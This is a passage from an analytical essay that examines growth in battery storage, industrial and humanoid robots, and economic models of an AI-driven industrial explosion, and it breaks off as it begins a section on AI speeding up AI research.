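The last two columns are always equal. If the stock doubles slightly faster, the recent additions exceed the earlier stock in every row. With a doubling time of $T$ years, the share of the stock that is less than two years old is $1 - 2^{-2/T}$, which exceeds one half whenever $T$ is below 2. The claim therefore means only that storage doubles in under two years, and it is not evidence of acceleration.

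Two years of additions can exceed all earlier installations even while growth slows. BloombergNEF forecasts that the world will add 1,173 GWh in 2026 and 2027 together, again more than the 747 GWh installed in all the years before. But the doubling time of the stock would lengthen from 1.3 to 1.7 years over the same period.

The stock is also still small. Solar's output and its share of supply in 2025 imply that the world generated about 31,800 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, or roughly 60 gigawatt-hours a minute. All the stationary batteries in place at the end of 2025 could store about 12 minutes' worth, but their combined power is 307 gigawatts, so they could meet only about a twelfth of world demand, for two and a half hours. By 2036, if BloombergNEF is right, the stored energy would equal about three hours of today's use. Storing twelve hours' worth would require almost six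 doublings from the 2025 level. That would take less than eight years at the current pace, but 21 years at the pace forecast for after 2027.

### What cheap storage changes

Batteries can be useful for solar power long before there are enough of them to power the whole world, because they only need to shift part of the midday output. Ember calculates that the batteries added in 2025 could shift 14 percent of that year's new solar generation to other hours. This matches 250 GWh of batteries charged and emptied once a day. In Chile and Australia the share was over 50 percent, and Ember's Nicolas Fulghum argues that at such levels a country can add solar panels without increasing its midday peak.

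The cost of electricity from a new four-hour battery fell 27 percent in 2025, to 78 dollars per megawatt-hour, according to TaiyangNews' *Battery Storage Project Costs In 2025 Dropped To Record Lows Since 2009* (2026). Developers completed 87 gigawatts of solar plants with storage that year, at an average of 57 dollars per megawatt-hour. The Straits Times' *Batteries come into focus in this electricity and energy roller-coaster*, an opinion column, compares the 78 dollars with about 100 for gas plants that burn imported liquefied gas. These benchmark costs predate the price rise of 2026, but the gap is large enough that batteries would probably still be cheaper.

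This is good evidence that batteries can carry solar power into the evening, but not that they can carry it into winter. A battery that stores summer sunshine for December completes one cycle a year instead of 365, so each unit of electricity it delivers has to cover several hundred times as much of the purchase price. Cheap storage also may not restore solar's old growth rate. InfoLink calculates that a four-hour battery raises the yearly return on a German solar project from 3.7 to 19.9 percent, yet it expects the world's solar additions to stay at around 700 gigawatts a year for the next decade.

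There is much less evidence about mobile robots. Electric Energy Online only lists humanoid robots among the emerging uses of batteries. Battery price does not seem to be the main constraint on these robots. A robot with a 2 kWh battery and an average draw of 500 watts would run for four hours on a charge. At 133 dollars per kWh, the 2025 price of packs for scooters and other small vehicles, its battery would cost 266 dollars. Halving that price would save very little on a machine that costs thousands, and the robot would run no longer. To work for eight hours, it would need a pack twice as heavy or cells with twice the energy density, which has been taking 18 years to double. Cheap packs do make it affordable to keep a charged spare for each robot and swap it in.

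## Robots

How fast the number of robots is growing depends on which machines count as robots. In 2025 factories installed about 600,000 industrial robots, typically arms that weld, lift or assemble. Businesses bought almost 250,000 professional service robots, which move goods, clean floors or guide visitors. Households bought 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly for chores such as vacuuming. Makers shipped between 7,000 and 16,000 humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape. Consumer robots make up more than 97 percent of the combined total. Robotaxis and delivery drones are counted separately.

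The first four rows of the table use *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* and *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, two 2026 releases by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body. The last row uses estimates by the research firm Counterpoint, including the 2026 forecast in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026).

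| Robots | Number | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial, in operation | 5 million | 9% | 8.0 |
| Industrial, installed in 2025 | 601,000 | 11% | 6.6 |
| Professional service, sold in 2025 | almost 250,000 | 24% | 3.2 |
| Consumer, sold in 2025 | 34.2 million | 37% | 2.2 |
| Humanoid, shipped in 2026 (forecast) | over 50,000 | 210% | 0.6 |

The stock of industrial robots has more than doubled in seven years. Its growth has slowed slightly to 9 percent a year, a rate that would double the stock in about eight years. AI compute would double more than ten times in those eight years at its current pace.

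Yearly installations have grown unevenly. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than double the number ten years earlier but 2 percent below the 2022 record, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). After the 11 percent rise in 2025, installations were only about 9 percent above that record. At the average growth rate from 2022 to 2025, they would take 25 years to double.

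China accounted for all of the growth in industrial robot installations in 2025. It installed 354,000 robots, or 59 percent of the world total. That was about 59,000 more than in 2024, roughly equal to the increase in the world total. Elsewhere, a 12 percent increase in the United States only partly offset declines in Japan and Germany. China already had around 2 million robots in its factories, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

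### Counting humanoids

Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 differ by a factor of about two. The IFR gives about 7,000, the research firm Omdia gives 13,000 (陳, *研究機構Omdia：2025年全球人形機器人出貨量中國居冠 智元市佔率榜首 宇樹科技緊追*), and Counterpoint gives 16,000 (Bug, *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*, 2026). Omdia and Counterpoint both attribute about 5,000 to the largest maker, AgiBot of Shanghai, so they disagree about the other makers.

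The IFR's figure is lower partly because it covers only robots taller than 140 centimetres, which leaves out the best-selling model, Unitree's G1, at about 130 centimetres. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) explains that the IFR also excludes consumer and military humanoids but doesn't require legs. Unitree has complained for months that AgiBot's total includes robots on wheels, according to Xataka's *Los envíos de robots humanoides se han triplicado* (2026).

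The IFR has no figure for humanoids in 2024 because it began counting them only with its 2025 data. Growth rates published by Counterpoint and IDC, another research firm, imply that makers shipped roughly 5,000 humanoids in the first half of 2025, so the total for all of 2024 was probably a few thousand at most.

For 2026 the counts are again far apart.

| Counted by | Period | Humanoids shipped |
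|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | January to June | over 22,000 |
| IDC | January to June | nearly 25,000 |
| Chinese industry group | January to June | over 40,000, from China alone |
| Counterpoint | January to September | over 38,000 |

The Chinese group's figure for half a year in one country, reported in 世界新聞網's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026), is higher than Counterpoint's for nine months worldwide. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) both cite IDC's count but give different percentages, possibly because one refers to Chinese buyers and the other to Chinese makers.

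The two research firms do agree that growth is very fast. IDC's figure for the first half of 2026 was 432 percent higher than a year earlier, which means doubling every five months. Counterpoint's was nearly four times its level a year earlier, or doubling about every six months. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) puts Counterpoint's count of third-quarter shipments at just over 16,000, compared with an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half, a doubling time of about eight months. This slower growth could be the start of a slowdown or only the usual variation between quarters.

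### Shows, research and work

Most of these robots don't do the work people imagine when they think of machines replacing workers. By Counterpoint's count, 33.6 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment and performances, and 27 percent into research and the collection of training data. Another 19 percent guided visitors or customers. Manufacturing took 12.8 percent and logistics 4.9 percent, so fewer than 4,000 of the 22,000 went to factories and warehouses. Including the guides, about 8,000 had jobs of some kind.

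Even the humanoid robots in factories are mostly there for testing. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were testing humanoids in single or double digits per plant. She said many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that wanted data for their AI models.

There are some signs of change. Counterpoint attributes most of the growth in the third quarter to parks, shops and other public places. The Chinese maker Galbot runs robots in pharmacies with the delivery company Meituan, a project that has moved from a pilot to daily operation. AgiBot's wheeled robots load machines and assemble parts for electronics and car-parts companies. Counterpoint still describes the use of humanoids in factories and warehouses as proof of concept, but expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

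Counterpoint earlier forecast that cumulative installations of humanoids would pass 100,000 by 2027, and that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72 percent of installations in 2027. Makers shipped about 54,000 humanoids between the start of 2025 and September 2026, so the total now looks easy to reach. The 72 percent share looks much harder, because those industries' share would have to quadruple from its level in early 2026.

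### Tesla's targets

In March 2025 Elon Musk told Tesla's staff that the company hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus humanoids that year and about ten times as many in 2026. Counterpoint estimates that Tesla had slightly under 5 percent of the 2025 market, or fewer than 800 robots, which is less than a sixth of its target for that year.

Tesla did start production on a new line in 2026, as planned, but at a far lower volume. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, cites a report by The Information that output rose from a few dozen a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted to exceed 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Tesla had published no total by early November, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus*. Even 1,000 a week from August through December would total only about 22,000, less than half the 50,000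 Musk had mentioned.

Most of these robots stay at Tesla for testing, training and data collection. Those that work in its factories do specific, programmed tasks in supervised areas. At the reported 300 a week, Tesla would have built about 1,300 robots in August, more than the fourth-largest maker shipped in the whole third quarter. Yet Tesla isn't among Counterpoint's top five. Counterpoint may be leaving out robots that stay with their maker, or the reported output may be too high.

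Musk's next target is 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). If Tesla built 400 a week in August 2026, its output would have to grow 50-fold in 16 months, doubling about every three months. Musk has warned that this could take longer. At Tesla's annual meeting in December, he said he expected Tesla to be making a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, and that large-scale production was much harder than building prototypes (MarketBeat, *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*, 2026).

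The Chinese robot maker UBTECH seems to be ahead of its plan. It raised its 2026 forecast for the Walker S series of factory robots to 5,000. A forecast is weaker evidence than deliveries, but Counterpoint's market shares imply that UBTECH shipped about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and over 3,000 in the third quarter. Part of that jump came from a new series for receptions and exhibitions rather than factories. Forecasters have also underestimated the Chinese market as a whole. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for the country from 28,000 to 50,000.

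### From 50,000 robots to four billion

Fast percentage growth is easy when the starting number is small. To get from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 to 50,000 in 2026, makers have to ship 34,000 more. Factories installed 59,000 more industrial robots in 2025 than in 2024, an increase of only 11 percent. A single customer can also noticeably change the humanoid total. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, equal to 6 percent of the world's shipments in the third quarter.

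Suppose shipments keep growing at the rate in Counterpoint's forecast, 3.1-fold a year, and no robot ever wears out.

| Year | Shipped that year | Total since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50,000 | 66,000 |
| 2028 | 480,000 | 700,000 |
| 2030 | 4.6 million | 6.8 million |
| 2032 | 44 million | 65 million |
| 2034 | 430 million | 630 million |
| 2036 | 4.1 billion | 6.0 billion |

The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so humanoids would outnumber them during 2036. That date depends heavily on the growth rate. It would be 2033 at IDC's rate of 5.3-fold a year, 2042 if shipments only doubled each year from 2026, and around 2111 if they grew by 11 percent a year, as installations of industrial robots did in 2025.

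Bank of America expects growth to slow well before then. It forecasts shipments of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, about a quarter of the number in the table. Its figure for 2026 looks high. By Counterpoint's count, makers would have to ship 52,000 in the fourth quarter to reach it, more than three times as many as in the third.

The calculation assumes that factories could make 4.1 billion robots in 2036, about 45 times the number of vehicles the car industry now makes in a year. Musk has suggested a price of around $20,000 for Optimus, according to iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026). At that price, the robots shipped in 2036 would cost $82 trillion, well over half the world's current annual output.

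The calculation also assumes that people will want billions of humanoid robots. Theme parks and laboratories will never need that many, so the growth could continue only if robots became good at jobs they can't yet do. Comparing the number of robots with the number of workers is misleading in any case, because a reliable robot that worked day and night could do more than one person's job, while one used for trade fair performances may not replace anyone.

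Ignoring robots that wear out makes little difference at first. If shipments triple every year, robots more than three years old make up only about 3 percent of the total. Replacement becomes a burden once growth slows. Factories installed 601,000 industrial robots in 2025, but the stock grew by only about 410,000, so almost a third of the new robots replaced old ones.

As with other young technologies, current data can't show where growth in humanoids will level off.

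### Hands, parts and training data

Tesla's managers say the hand is the hardest part of Optimus to develop. A humanlike hand has to fit many joints into a small space and survive constant contact with objects. Lambert reports that Tesla's hands are fragile, that parts on the assembly line are sometimes misaligned, and that suppliers struggle to maintain quality at higher volumes.

Musk wants the robots to do dangerous and repetitive work around the clock, so they must be very durable. A robot that grasps something every ten seconds makes more than three million grasps a year, so a hand that wears out after a million would last less than four months.

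*Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) reports that Tesla still has to sort out about 10,000 components and details of production. Even if each of 10,000 parts had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being faulty, about 63 percent of robots would have at least one faulty part. Tesla also depends on rare-earth magnets for compact electric motors, and China restricts the supply of these magnets.

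A high success rate on each movement may still not be good enough. The robot in the example makes 2,880 grasps in an eight-hour shift. With 99 percent success it fails about 29 times, and with 99.9 percent about three times. If a person has to step in each time, the robot saves little labour. According to Counterpoint, Galbot's shops expose weaknesses that laboratory tests miss, because products change often and the robots work at all hours.

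Training data are another constraint. Developers of language models could start with an enormous amount of existing text, but nobody had collected a comparable record of how objects feel and move when a hand grips them. Robot makers therefore have to produce much of their own data. Tesla is building an "Optimus Academy" where robots practise tasks to generate it. The IFR says most humanoids in use are specialized and many need a remote human operator. It also lists safety standards, maintenance costs and the lack of a strong business case as obstacles.

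The clearest measurements of robots learning a physical task come from driving. Waymo took many years to reach a mileage that it then doubled within months. Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the third quarter of 2026, and the company reported eightfold growth in that quarter. The two companies' experience suggests that robots can spread quickly once they are reliable enough to work alone, but that reaching that reliability can take many years.

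Shipment figures don't provide a comparable measure of humanoids' skill. In October, Musk promised a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. The average number of hours a robot works unaided between failures would be much better evidence.

### Why growth could speed up

The best argument for faster growth in production is that manufacturers can use the existing electric car industry to make humanoids, since both products need motors, batteries, sensors and control electronics. Tesla cleared its Model S and Model X assembly lines in 46 days to make room for Optimus, and moved workers and engineers from cars to robots. By October it had installed most of the equipment for a line designed to make a million robots a year. It is also building a second plant in Texas with a planned capacity of 10 million a year.

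As with AI chips, converting existing factories allows a fast start but works only once. Robots also have to compete for scarce rare-earth magnets with electric cars, most of which use them, and car factories have no experience of making robot hands.

Better AI could increase demand for robots much more. An industrial robot usually repeats a task that an engineer programmed, and each new task requires more engineering. If one AI model could control a robot across many tasks, the same machine could serve many kinds of customer, and a software update could improve every robot already sold. Xataka reports that developers are combining models that turn images and instructions into movements with "world models", which predict what will happen next. They hope this will help robots with long, complicated tasks, which are currently one of robots' main weaknesses.

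More robots at work would also supply more training data, which could improve the models and attract more buyers. Like solar's feedback loop, this one depends on customer demand and doesn't guarantee acceleration. It is weak so far because Optimus and its competitors collect much of their data in training centres rather than in paid work.

The IFR expects AI and easier programming to open up new uses for industrial robots, but it forecasts only modest growth, to 806,000 installations in 2029. At that rate, installations would double every nine and a half years from 2025. The IFR counts humanoids separately, so a breakthrough in general-purpose robots might not appear in these figures. Such a breakthrough should raise the share of humanoids that go to factories and warehouses, which was less than 18 percent in the first half of 2026.

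## Automated industry that builds more of itself

General-purpose robots would matter most to the argument for a singularity if they could make more of themselves. People now do much of the work of producing chips, solar panels, batteries and robots, and each of these grows at its own pace. If machines did all of that work, factories, power stations, chips and robots could together produce more of all four. They would then grow as a single exponential, at a rate set by how quickly the whole system could copy itself.

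That rate depends on the self-replication time, the time a set of machines needs to produce a copy of itself, including all its inputs.

### The slowest part to copy

Imagine an automated economy that contains only robots and generators, with one generator to power each robot. Take some made-up numbers: a robot needs 0.1 years to build another robot and 0.9 years to build a generator. The robot seems able to copy itself in about five weeks, but the copy can't work without power, and a robot with its generator takes a full year. If $R$ is the number of working pairs, $a$ the time to build a robot and $b$ the time to build a generator, then

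$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{R}{a+b}$$

The pairs grow exponentially and double every $(a+b)\ln 2$ years, or 8.3 months. (Doubling takes less than a year because each new pair starts building at once.)

| Case | Years per robot | Years per generator | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| Robots ten times easier to build | 0.01 | 0.9 | 7.6 |
| Generators ten times easier to build | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.6 |

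A tenfold improvement in generators makes growth five times as fast, but the same improvement in robots hardly changes the pace. Even if robots took no time to build, the doubling time would be 7.5 months. A short doubling time for robots or AI chips alone therefore doesn't show how fast an automated economy could grow.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide the process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots replace the workers, and factories full of robots build more factories and robots. Finally, atomic-scale machines do the building, because small things take less time to make than large ones.

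In the first stage, AI could watch workers through cameras and microphones and tell each of them how to do the job better. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would double output per worker, since the best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better planning would bring ordinary firms up to the level of the best, which are about three times as productive. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would take up manual work, doubling the manual workforce. Together, these changes would multiply output by twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten. The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests this could happen within a few years.

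A tenfold gain looks too high. The factors overlap, since the best firms are productive partly because they employ good workers and own good machines. Doubling the number of workers also wouldn't double output unless the number of machines doubled too. Even a tenfold gain would happen only once and equal a little over three doublings, after which growth would have to come from the robots.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the robots' doubling time in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers used physical capital worth about twice the value they added that year, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they use. AI management could cut that time to between a quarter and a half, and running the factories day and night should more than make up for the cost of labour, which gives a doubling time of a year or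 less.

The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that worked around the clock, at the pace of a very good worker, might do the work of six labourers who each earn 40,000 dollars a year. If it cost 100,000 dollars, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price applies only if the factories already exist, and building new ones quickly is expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human planning and design lowers it to about one year.

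They put less weight on the second method. Their main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". Even a few years would be faster than the most recent doubling in the number of robots, which by their figures took six years.

### How learning could shorten the doublings

Davidson and Hadshar write that robots would multiply at a constant rate if robot technology stayed the same, and that this rate would double if robots became twice as easy to make. They therefore ask how many times production must double before costs halve. For the economy as a whole, it takes about three doublings, and they think one to five is likely for robots. The cost of solar modules halves after about 2.7 doublings.

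Suppose the growth rate doubles each time the stock of machines $A$ has doubled $n$ times. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{1+1/n}$$

This is von Foerster's hyperbolic equation for world population, with machines in place of people. If the first doubling takes a year, the learning rate determines the rest:

| Doublings needed to halve costs | Each doubling is shorter than the last by | Time until the curve reaches infinity (years) |
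|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 21% | 4.8 |
| 5 | 13% | 7.7 |

Davidson and Hadshar don't expect anything to become infinite. They use biology to estimate the fastest plausible pace of growth. They conclude that robots might eventually double in number in days or weeks, since rats can do so in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Once the doubling time reached such a minimum, growth would be exponential again.

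Learning would also have to lower the cost of everything the robots need. Davidson and Hadshar concede that a kind of factory, machine or infrastructure whose costs fell more slowly could hold back the rest, as generators do in the example above.

### What input-output tables imply

Government statisticians compile input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. In the 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) uses these tables to calculate how fast an automated economy could grow. He takes American data for 2017, covering 398 industries, and adds figures for the equipment each industry owns and how fast that equipment wears out.

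Let $x$ list the yearly output of every industry. The table $A$ gives the materials and services each industry uses up per dollar of output, $D$ the equipment it must replace and $B$ the equipment it must own. If all output goes back into production and every industry grows at the same rate $\lambda$, then

$$x = Ax + Dx + \lambda Bx$$

Output has to cover supplies, replacements and the new equipment needed for growth. The largest $\lambda$ that satisfies the equation is the fastest growth these production methods allow, and the matching $x$ is the mix of industries that achieves it. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out this method. With a single industry, $\lambda$ is the output left after supplies and replacements, divided by the equipment the industry uses.

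Binder starts by assuming that labour is free, then adds one obstacle at a time. He considers plants that run as they do now, plants that run day and night with realistic stoppages, and plants that never stop. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in years.

| Obstacles included so far | Plants run as now | Day and night, with stoppages | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
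| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and fossil fuel costs rise | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

He expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. It would double in about a year if everything were reinvested, and in up to about two years with a moderate rate of saving. Data from other rich countries give similar results. Binder drafted the technical appendices with heavy help from AI. In May 2026 he lowered the growth rates somewhat after revising his assumptions about robots and computing.

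Robots make up only 1.4 percent of output in the fastest-growing mix of industries, and data centres 0.5 percent, while construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 percent and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent. Binder assumes that a robot costs 30,000 dollars and works around the clock, replacing labour worth 30 dollars an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the middle column rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a summary for general readers, claims that a tenfold increase would make no significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

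### Ore, oil and sunlight

Growing industries have to mine poorer ores, which takes more equipment per tonne of metal. Binder estimates that over the first few doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment as now. This would barely slow the economy, because mining is a small part of it.

Fuel matters more, because building up four times today's capital would use most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder therefore calculates growth for an economy that runs entirely on electricity. Assuming plants run day and night, and ignoring delays and consumption, he finds that this economy would double every 1.5 years on solar panels with four-hour batteries at the costs expected for 2030, and every 1.4 years on nuclear power. The equivalent figure for fossil fuels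 at today's costs is 0.9 years.

The one-year result thus depends largely on fossil fuels. Binder's allowance for fuel and mining in the table lengthens the doubling time only to 1.0 years, far less than switching to solar would. If delays and consumption slowed a solar economy in the same proportion as in the table, it would double in about 1.8 years with everything reinvested and about 3.4 years with moderate saving. The true figures would be higher, because four hours of storage doesn't last through the night, let alone the winter.

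### From today's economy to the fastest one

An economy can grow at its top speed only once it has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many houses, shops and offices for that, and too few machine-tool factories. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out the quickest way to reach the right mix, starting from full automation and without letting people's consumption fall below its present level.

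He measures the size of the economy by its energy output, because everything needs energy and adding power stations is slow. If half of all income goes into investment and new capital takes six months to become useful, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3 years. Converting existing buildings and machines saves a few months at most, because most are already in use and houses are of little use for building factories.

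The size of the initial investment matters little. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of the economy's output into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13 percent. It still doubles in about twelve years if they invest only 0.1 percent, because the automated sector soon grows mostly from its own production.

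In Binder's model, doubling times shrink rapidly during this transition, then stop shrinking once the mix of industries is right. World output now doubles about every twenty years, so doublings of 4.3 and then 2.3 years would look like the start of hyperbolic growth. A hyperbola that continued this pattern would reach infinity about nine years after the first of these doublings began.

If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in a decade, but this growth would still be exponential and would not reach a singularity in finite time. *Eureka all day long* reports the same conclusion from Trammell and Korinek's review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023): with full automation but no improvement in technology, growth settles at a constant rate that depends on the share of output the economy reinvests.

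### Better methods and the time it takes to build

Binder's one-year figure is a limit only for today's production methods. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he lets the methods change, though only to ones that firms use now or have used before. Automated factories don't need offices, canteens or payroll departments. When the economy doubles every year, cheap, short-lived equipment makes more sense than machines that last thirty years. And when robots make labour cheap, some old techniques become attractive again. A steel mill of 1947, for example, employed many more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne. Together these changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, before consumption. This estimate is less secure than the first because it extrapolates from small changes in wages and equipment to enormous ones.

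Construction time becomes a greater obstacle as growth speeds up. Suppose each unit of capital $K$ produces $a$ units of new capital a year, and new capital becomes useful only after a delay $\tau$. The growth rate $g$ then satisfies

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = a\,K(t-\tau), \qquad g = a\,e^{-g\tau}$$

With a delay of half a year and $a = 0.8$, capital doubles about every 14 months. Making capital twenty times as productive ($a = 16$) raises the growth rate $g$ only 5.4-fold, which cuts the doubling time to 2.6 months. When growth is fast, $g$ rises roughly with the logarithm of $a$.

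In Davidson and Hadshar's account, learning lowers costs, which makes growth hyperbolic. But if every round of building takes a minimum time that no technology can shorten, the growth rate eventually rises only with the logarithm of the stock of machines. This is Ord's intermediate case, in which growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity.

### Estimates that start from money

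Binder starts from full automation. Epoch AI tries to describe the path there with an economic model, *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys computing power, which is used to train and run more capable AI systems. These automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment. In the default version, world output grows 23 percent in 2027, as economists on the podcast *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics* point out with some astonishment. At that rate, output would double in 3.3 years.

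Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports that the model also implies that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was 25 trillion dollars. Actual spending is only now approaching 1 trillion a year. Epoch AI explains that the figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about 50 trillion dollars a year, and AI could capture much of that. But investors would spend that much only if they were nearly certain that more computing power would lead to full automation. The model has optional settings for investors' uncertainty and for benefits that go to competitors, and Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* calls the findings early results that need more investigation. The 23 percent is best read as what could happen if everyone already knew that automation would work.

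An analysis by the research organisation RAND finds much slower growth from a similar premise. It compares a world where AI only assists people with one where AI can completely replace them, and finds that the second grows faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year. Added to growth of 3 percent, that would double output in about ten and a half years. RAND measures gross domestic product, whereas Binder counts physical goods and avoids converting them into money, because machines that make everything would cause prices to collapse. The two measures could diverge widely, but the gap between one year and ten also shows how much the result depends on the choice of model.

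### What if automation is incomplete?

Binder's calculation assumes full automation, so it can't be evidence that full automation will happen. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. Binder largely accepts this. He argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

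He gives reasons to expect robots to follow from capable AI. A system that could do every job a person can do remotely would need the spatial reasoning and real-time control that robots lack today. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled work when something intelligent controls them. The argument is good on skill but weaker on cost and durability. Remote-controlled arms were worth using only where a person couldn't go, and Tesla still struggles to make robot hands that last.

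Binder also thinks a few tasks that are hard to automate would limit growth only modestly. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that the tasks need similar amounts of work and that anyone can learn the remaining one. A 20-fold increase is also only a little over four doublings, after which growth would depend on automating that task too.

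### Who would buy it all?

Solar power's feedback loop depends on customers. In an automated economy, most customers would be other factories. A steel mill would sell to a machine maker, which would sell to a mine, and growth could continue without households buying more.

This expansion would still require demand for more factories. Binder points to unmet needs, since giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. He also expects competition to keep investment high. If two countries start equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much after two years, and he thinks few governments would accept falling that far behind.

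The first reply accounts for only three or four doublings, and only if people who no longer earn wages have some other income. The second could hold for longer, but it is a claim about politics that can't be tested with the input-output tables. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. An economy whose owners were content with less growth would take longer.

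### Permits, materials and land

Binder's fastest estimates leave out the time it takes to get permits. He expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not stop it, because the profits would be enormous and a country that refused the robots would lose out to one that allowed them. That may be true in the long run, but it leaves the length of the delay unknown. China's change to its solar pricing helped shrink global solar installations this year, even though panels were cheap and factories had spare capacity.

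Slow construction is less of a problem for his conclusion. Factories usually take one to two years to build, though Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days. Because materials arrive gradually, the average delay before they become useful is about half the construction time. Even if new structures took two full years to become useful, the economy in the middle column would double in about 1.4 years, before accounting for fuel costs or consumption.

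Minerals are harder to judge. Binder is probably right that there is enough ore for industry to double several times, but his tables record averages for whole industries, so they can't show a shortage of one item that has no substitute, such as a rare-earth magnet or a chipmaking machine that only one company builds.

Energy and land eventually limit any version of the process. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power $10^{14}$ humanoid robots, each using as much energy as a human body. To generate that much electricity, solar panels with 25 percent efficiency would have to cover a fifth of the planet's surface, equal to more than two thirds of its land. By Kurzweil's estimate of total sunlight, 5 percent is about 500 times as much energy as people use now. An economy that doubled every year would need that much energy in nine years, unless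 it learned to produce much more with each unit. Beyond that point, Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to slow until machines can collect energy and materials in space.

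## AI systems that speed up AI research

People who expect doubling times to keep shrinking rely mainly on a feedback loop in software, where AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They focus on software because a better training method can run on existing chips, while a factory takes months to build.

In 1965, I. J. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design machines better than people can. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularized the name recursive self-improvement for this process. Some writers use the term for any help that AI gives to AI research, while others use it only for research done without people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Good's conclusion doesn't follow automatically. AI could take over all of the research and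 still fail to keep speeding it up if each improvement takes more work than the last.

### When research outruns harder ideas

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. A company could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which would cause a one-time jump in the pace of progress. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on how quickly ideas became harder to find.

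The usual model comes from the economics of innovation. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much it achieves with a given amount of computing, and $L$ the research effort:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

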